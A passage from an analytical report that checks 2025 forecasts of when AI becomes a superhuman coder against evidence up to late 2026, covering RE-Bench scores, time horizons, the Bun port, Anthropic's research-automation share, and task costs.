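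This comparison is rough, since METR used general test scores and compared progress with 2025, not 2024. It also can't show that AI has crossed any particular gap. A faster pace at one company doesn't contradict Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion, because Anthropic could still add staff and computing power as its models improved.

### The assumption of no slowdown

All of these calculations assume that laboratories will use their AI systems for research as soon as they can. Lifland and Jurkovic explicitly excluded slowdowns imposed by governments or companies, major catastrophes, and supply chain disruptions. Laboratories have already departed from that assumption by pausing some training in 2026, but the pauses did not stop AI research.

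A complete pause delays the superhuman coder by the length of the pause, however fast progress was at the time. Limits on how laboratories use AI internally also cause delay, even though research continues. Suppose a laboratory in Lifland's median case reaches the halfway point and then, for safety reasons, doesn't allow newer systems to help with its research. The multiplier stays at 3.15, so the second half of the path takes about ten months instead of seven.

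Limits on computing power could matter more. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If computing power contributed only half as much to progress as Lifland assumed, crossing his gaps would take about 26 months instead of 22, even if AI helped just as much. The real delay would probably be longer, because researchers would also have less computing power for the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

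## Which gaps had been crossed by late 2026?

By October 2026, 18 months after Lifland and Jurkovic published their milestones, no public evidence showed that AI had fully met any of them. But AI had come close to saturating RE-Bench, and it could do parts of what several later milestones require.

Each milestone includes all the earlier ones, so strictly speaking, AI can't meet any of the later ones until it can do month-long projects without tests. The judgments in the table instead cover only the ability that each gap adds.

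| Milestone | Status in October 2026 | How the April 2025 estimates look |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench saturation | Partly met | Dates in 2026 look about right |
| Time horizon | Partly met | Too early to judge |
| Engineering complexity | Partly met | FutureSearch's 11 months looks too large for work with tests |
| Feedback loops | Not met | Jurkovic's 3 months looks too small |
| Parallel projects | Not measured | Too early to judge |
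| Specialization | Partly met | Small estimates look reasonable |
| Cost and speed | Not met | Lifland's 6.9 months and Jurkovic's 6 look too small |
| Other | Not measured | Too early to judge |

The verdict on feedback loops follows from the lag of 7 to 15 months between scored and unscored work. Jurkovic expected half of the feedback gap to disappear by the time AI could handle long projects, but half of that lag is 3.5 to 7.5 months, which is more than his median. The "other" gap covers whatever remains after the named gaps, so nobody can measure it until AI has crossed those.

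### RE-Bench scores since 2025

In the AI 2025 Forecasting Survey, 421 people predicted the best RE-Bench score at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, their median forecast was 1.1 and the question resolved at 1.13, Gemini 3 Pro's score. Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better, but they had no comparable score.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) gives a lower score, 1.04, for Gemini 3 Pro, which would make the median forecast slightly too high instead of slightly too low. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 1.27 in February 2026 in Deep Think mode, in which it reasons for longer. On one task it cut the running time of a fine-tuning script from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 seconds for the human reference solution.

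A score of 1.27 is below the forecasters' threshold of 1.5, but the two numbers aren't quite comparable. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) leaves out the benchmark's two tasks that need internet access, while Lifland and Jurkovic left out Scaling Law Experiment and Restricted MLM Architecture. The two sets of five tasks therefore have only three in common.

Google also gives its agents 32 hours per task, split into 16 two-hour attempts, while the forecasters' curve assumed 16 hours in total. On most tasks, only the best attempt counts. On Scaling Law Experiment, where the agent can't see its score, Google averages the attempts, which removes most of the benefit of a lucky run.

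Longer reasoning also costs more, which makes it harder to stay within the forecasters' limit of a person's wages. In Google's cybersecurity tests, Deep Think did considerably worse than the ordinary mode once the company accounted for the cost of running it.

Despite these differences, a rough projection supports the forecasters' dates. An S-curve with their ceiling of 2.0, drawn through 0.61 at the end of 2024 and 1.27 in February 2026, reaches 1.5 around August 2026. With a ceiling of 1.67, the average of METR's midpoints, the curve reaches 1.5 almost three months later. Both dates fall between Jurkovic's median of spring 2026 and Lifland's of early 2027.

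METR's own test runs suggest saturation may have come even earlier. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* collects the results of those runs, which METR scored as pass or fail.

| Model | Share of RE-Bench runs that passed |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3% |
| o3 | 19% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% |

RE-Bench is already saturated under METR's pass/fail scoring, because Opus 4.6 passes 97% of the time and a better model could gain at most three percentage points. The pass mark is the average human score, which is far below 1.5. The pass rate doesn't measure how far Opus 4.6 exceeds that average.

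Gemini 3 Pro's results help relate the two scales. It passed only about a third of METR's runs but averaged more than 1 when Google kept the best of 16 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 35% chance of passing, at least one of the 16 would pass 99.9% of the time. Opus 4.6 would probably score well above Gemini 3 Pro under the same rules and may have reached 1.5 as early as February 2026.

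Google still uses RE-Bench as an early warning. The alert is meant to trigger before a model can fully automate, at a similar cost, the work of any team at Google that improves AI capabilities. Google hasn't said in these reports what score would trigger the alert, only that 1.27 is too low. It reasons that AI is unlikely to speed up AI progress much while scores stay low. A high score would be a reason to investigate further, but wouldn't by itself show that AI could do a team's work.

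Anthropic has a similar task, in which a model has to make training code run faster. The best result rose from about 3 times the original speed in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, doubling roughly every 2.7 months. But the size of a speed-up depends on how slow the starting code was, and the task is scored automatically by running time, so the result provides little evidence about any gap after saturation.

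### Month-long projects

The time-horizon milestone requires 80% success on a wide variety of AI research projects that take people about a month, with clear instructions and automatic tests. METR's suite contains few tasks close to that long. Ajeya Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), counts 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably.

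Agents had done much longer jobs when the instructions were unusually exact. Cotra describes agents that wrote a web browser and a C compiler and ported a very large game, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. The results had faults but were better than most people expected. She estimates that agents already had a time horizon of more than 100 hours on software tasks specified this precisely.

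Such projects match the milestone fairly well, because both come with clear instructions and tests. But they don't provide a success rate. If ten teams try a month-long project and only the three that succeed publish their results, readers don't learn about the seven failures. The projects also cover a narrow range of software, and most have little to do with AI research.

METR's horizon estimates are much less favourable. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon is about 12 hours and the 80% horizon is about 70 minutes. A success curve through those two points predicts that the model passes about 56% of eight-hour tasks. Opus 4.6 passed 97% of its runs on RE-Bench tasks, all of which METR counts as eight hours long. RE-Bench is therefore much easier for this model than most tasks of the same nominal length.

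This matters for the size of the first gap. Lifland assumed that a system that saturates RE-Bench would have an 80% horizon of about 2.7 hours with top experts setting the human times, or roughly 14 hours on METR's scale. Opus 4.6's horizon was about a twelfth of that. If it had indeed saturated RE-Bench, the starting point for the gap was

log₂(14 × 60 / 70) ≈ 3.6 doublings

further back than he thought. At his three months per doubling, the extra distance would add 11 months to his estimate of 18.

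The showcase projects, by contrast, suggest that the gap was close to zero for work with exact instructions, if AI could already do month-long projects at about the time it saturated RE-Bench. The two kinds of evidence disagree because they concern different tasks and different levels of reliability. Only a set of month-long AI research projects, with every failure counted, could show which kind of evidence is closer to the forecasters' milestone.

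Cotra also argues that long projects may be less of an obstacle than their length suggests. A project that takes many months usually consists of smaller jobs, whereas an hour of debugging is almost impossible to divide among several people. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some of them might manage a large project by dividing it among the rest and recording its progress. AI could then advance steadily on projects of any length.

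She doesn't expect this to work fully, since dividing a six-month project into such clean parts might take a person two months. But even partial success would change the forecast. Lifland and Jurkovic's median requirement for the first milestone is 89 hours, close to Cotra's 80, but they expected the requirement to rise to about six months as AI crossed the later gaps. If long projects divide well, much of that increase is unnecessary.

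### The Bun port and large codebases

The best-known example of AI work in a large codebase is the port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript. In July 2026 Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, reported that about 50 agent workflows had ported 535,496 lines of code in 11 days, with one engineer supervising.

This is slightly more than the 500,000 lines in the engineering-complexity milestone. A port also involves rewriting most of the code, far more than the 20,000 changed lines the milestone requires. The project therefore easily meets the milestone's size requirements.

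The agents' ability to check their work matters more than the port's size. In a port, the old program defines what the new one should do. An agent can run both on the same input and compare the results, and it can reuse any existing test that checks the program's behaviour from outside. The engineering milestone allows all of this help, but the feedback milestone doesn't. The Bun port is therefore evidence about the engineering gap, but provides almost none about the feedback gap.

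Ports are also easier than other large projects because the overall design already exists, so someone can divide the old code into parts and give each part to a different agent. An engineer who adds a major feature has to decide what the parts should be. One successful port is too little evidence to estimate a success rate, and the supervising engineer may have supplied some of the judgement that the milestone requires of AI.

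The Indian Express article *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google’s new AI model* (2026) reports that Google's engineers use its newest model for large-scale codebase migrations, debugging and algorithm design. A migration, like a port, usually has to preserve what the software does. Google's claim suggests that the Bun port wasn't an isolated case, but it includes no success rates.

FutureSearch's 11-month gap looks too large for work like these examples, while Lifland and Jurkovic's three months is still plausible, though the comparison is rough. Cotra described agents' month-long projects in February 2026, and Sumner described the Bun port five months later. Even if AI was progressing twice as fast as in 2024, those five months equal only ten months of progress at the 2024 pace. The gap could be shorter still, because agents might have been able to port Bun well before anyone asked them to.

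FutureSearch may still be right about finding and fixing bugs in large codebases, which a port doesn't test directly. Its forecasters also left open whether developers would need synthetic training data for work on this scale, and the public accounts don't settle this.

### Work on a laboratory's own projects

The specialization milestone concerns the exact projects that frontier laboratories pursue. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise the work in this category.

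Anthropic also used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. If these models always overestimate that share by the same factor, the estimates are too high but the growth rate is right. If newer models overestimate it more, or are better at detecting work that Claude did, some of the growth may not be real. People outside Anthropic could check this by rating a random sample of the same projects.

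The share of work that Claude led rose from at most 1% to about 26% within six months. If the odds of Claude leading a given piece of work kept rising at that pace, it would lead 90% of the work by early 2027. But this projection is weak evidence that full automation is close, because two ratings can't establish a trend and Claude probably took over the easiest quarter of the work first.

The index does suggest that a laboratory's private code and methods aren't a large separate obstacle. Claude was doing a substantial part of the work on Anthropic's own projects while it still had trouble with unscored work in general. All three estimates of the specialization gap are below two and a half months, and nothing in Anthropic's results suggests they should be much larger. A direct test would compare the same agents on similar tasks inside and outside a laboratory.

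There is even less evidence for parallel projects. Anthropic's headline figures don't show how much of the work involved several codebases that have to fit together. Google's closest example is a demonstration in which a team of Gemini 4 Argon agents looked for memory savings across the company's data centres and applied them. According to The Indian Express, this freed more than 300 tebibytes of memory, and Google expects to save 500 to 1,000 tebibytes in total.

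The agents in that demonstration had to change many connected systems without breaking them, which is part of what the milestone requires. But they had an automatic score, because memory use is easy to measure. The milestone involves vaguely described projects, such as a training pipeline, an experiment pipeline and a data analysis pipeline that have to work together. Without a success rate on similar projects, nobody can say whether the forecasters' estimate of one or two months was right.

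### Prices, speed and the cost of a whole task

Lifland's estimate for the cost-and-speed gap started from Epoch AI's finding that the price of a fixed level of performance falls by a median of 50-fold a year. That figure tracks the price of tokens, the small units of text that models read and write, but the cost of a task also depends on how many tokens the model uses.

In one of Jurkovic's examples, DeepSeek R1 roughly matched the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet about half a year later. Its input tokens cost a sixth as much, and its output tokens less than a seventh. But it used about twice as many tokens, so the cost of a task fell only about threefold, a rate of roughly tenfold a year. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of whole tasks fell more slowly than Epoch AI's token prices suggest.

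Frontier prices are further evidence of this. Gemini 4 Argon costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, only a third less than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's $3 and $15. Because Argon is far more capable, the price of a given level of ability has fallen much further. But Google has also raised its maximum output from 64,000 tokens to a million. At Argon's price, that raises the cost of the longest possible response from 64 cents to $10.

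Jurkovic had suggested that developers might never let the first capable systems become much more expensive than people. So far this looks right, because even a $10 response costs only what an engineer earns in a few minutes. But a long project may need thousands of such responses, and a superhuman coder has to be much faster and more numerous than the engineers, as well as affordable.

Speed has improved much less than cost. In the data Lifland used, cost fell 300-fold while speed rose only 3.5-fold. He expected agents to gain more speed by finishing tasks with fewer tokens, but Argon's longer output limit suggests that at least some of the hardest work is using more tokens.

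The Bun port gives a rough idea of how far agents are from the 30-fold speed that a superhuman coder needs. If an engineer could port 500 lines a day, which is an invented figure, the whole job would take 1,071 working days. The agents finished it about 97 times as fast. Dividing that speedup by the 50 workflows makes each one about twice as fast as an engineer. If an engineer could port only 100 lines a day, each workflow was about ten times as fast. Both figures are well short of 30-fold, and a port suits agents better than most work does.

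So the original medians of 6 and 6.9 months look too small. FutureSearch's 13.5 months and Lifland and Jurkovic's corrected 14 months have held up better, but even they may be too small if the cost of a task falls only tenfold a year. The automated coder doesn't have to cross this gap.

### AI 2027's pace compared with events

The forecasters have also checked how closely events followed AI 2027 as a whole. For each prediction, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates a pace, where 1 means events moved as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. The first grading used results up to the end of 2025.

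| Measure | AI 2027 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Corrected model's path | 1.04 times the predicted pace |

The project put the overall pace at about 65%, giving each category of prediction equal weight. If every prediction counts equally, the mean pace is 75% and the median 84%. These figures are higher because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The project chose the lower figure because it considers capabilities more informative than computing power.

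Uplift was the furthest behind, and its low grade reflects both slow growth and too high a starting estimate. After METR found that early-2025 tools slowed developers down, the forecasters lowered their estimate of uplift at the beginning of the scenario. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was then about the same as their original estimate for the beginning.

If events continue at 65% of the speed in AI 2027, an event that the scenario places t months after April 2025 would arrive t / 0.65 months after that date. The scenario's superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, after 23 months. At 65% speed, it would take 35 months and arrive in March 2028. At the 70% to 90% pace estimated in the project's August 2026 grading, it would arrive between about June 2027 and January 2028.

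This adjustment assumes that the scenario's later stages slow by the same proportion as its early ones. The AI Futures Project expects computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in later years, and therefore adds about half a year to a year to its own projection for the period in which AI takes over research. None of the graded predictions was a gap milestone, so a pace of 65% or 90% doesn't show how much of any gap AI had crossed.

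The time horizon was almost exactly on the scenario's schedule at the end of 2025, but this early match can be misleading because the scenario's path then becomes much steeper, reaching an 80% horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. To reach that from Opus 4.6's 70 minutes in February, the horizon would have to double 6.7 times in less than 11 months, or about every seven weeks, whereas it had recently been doubling about every five months.

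(The AI Futures Project also found that the horizon had moved at only 0.66 times the pace of the path on its original published graph, which contained an error. Readers who remember that graph will have a different impression of how well the forecast did.)

Forecasters in the 2025 survey overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified but underestimated it on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity problems, where they expected 62% and the best model scored 82%. They also underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, expecting $16 billion when the result was $30.4 billion. Accurate forecasts of RE-Bench scores therefore did not guarantee accurate forecasts of AI's usefulness.

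Cotra's January forecast of a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026 relied too much on the long-run trend. After Opus 4.6 came out a few weeks later, she guessed that the best 50% horizon would exceed 100 hours on tasks like METR's, if anyone could still measure it. The new figure is two doublings higher, so at four months per doubling her January forecast was about eight months too slow.

She also went back to an estimate she had made in January, a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2026. Other forecasters had since persuaded her that this was a little high. She still thought full automation by then was unlikely, because AI systems seemed to lack research judgement and creativity, but she no longer saw any solid trend that would rule it out.
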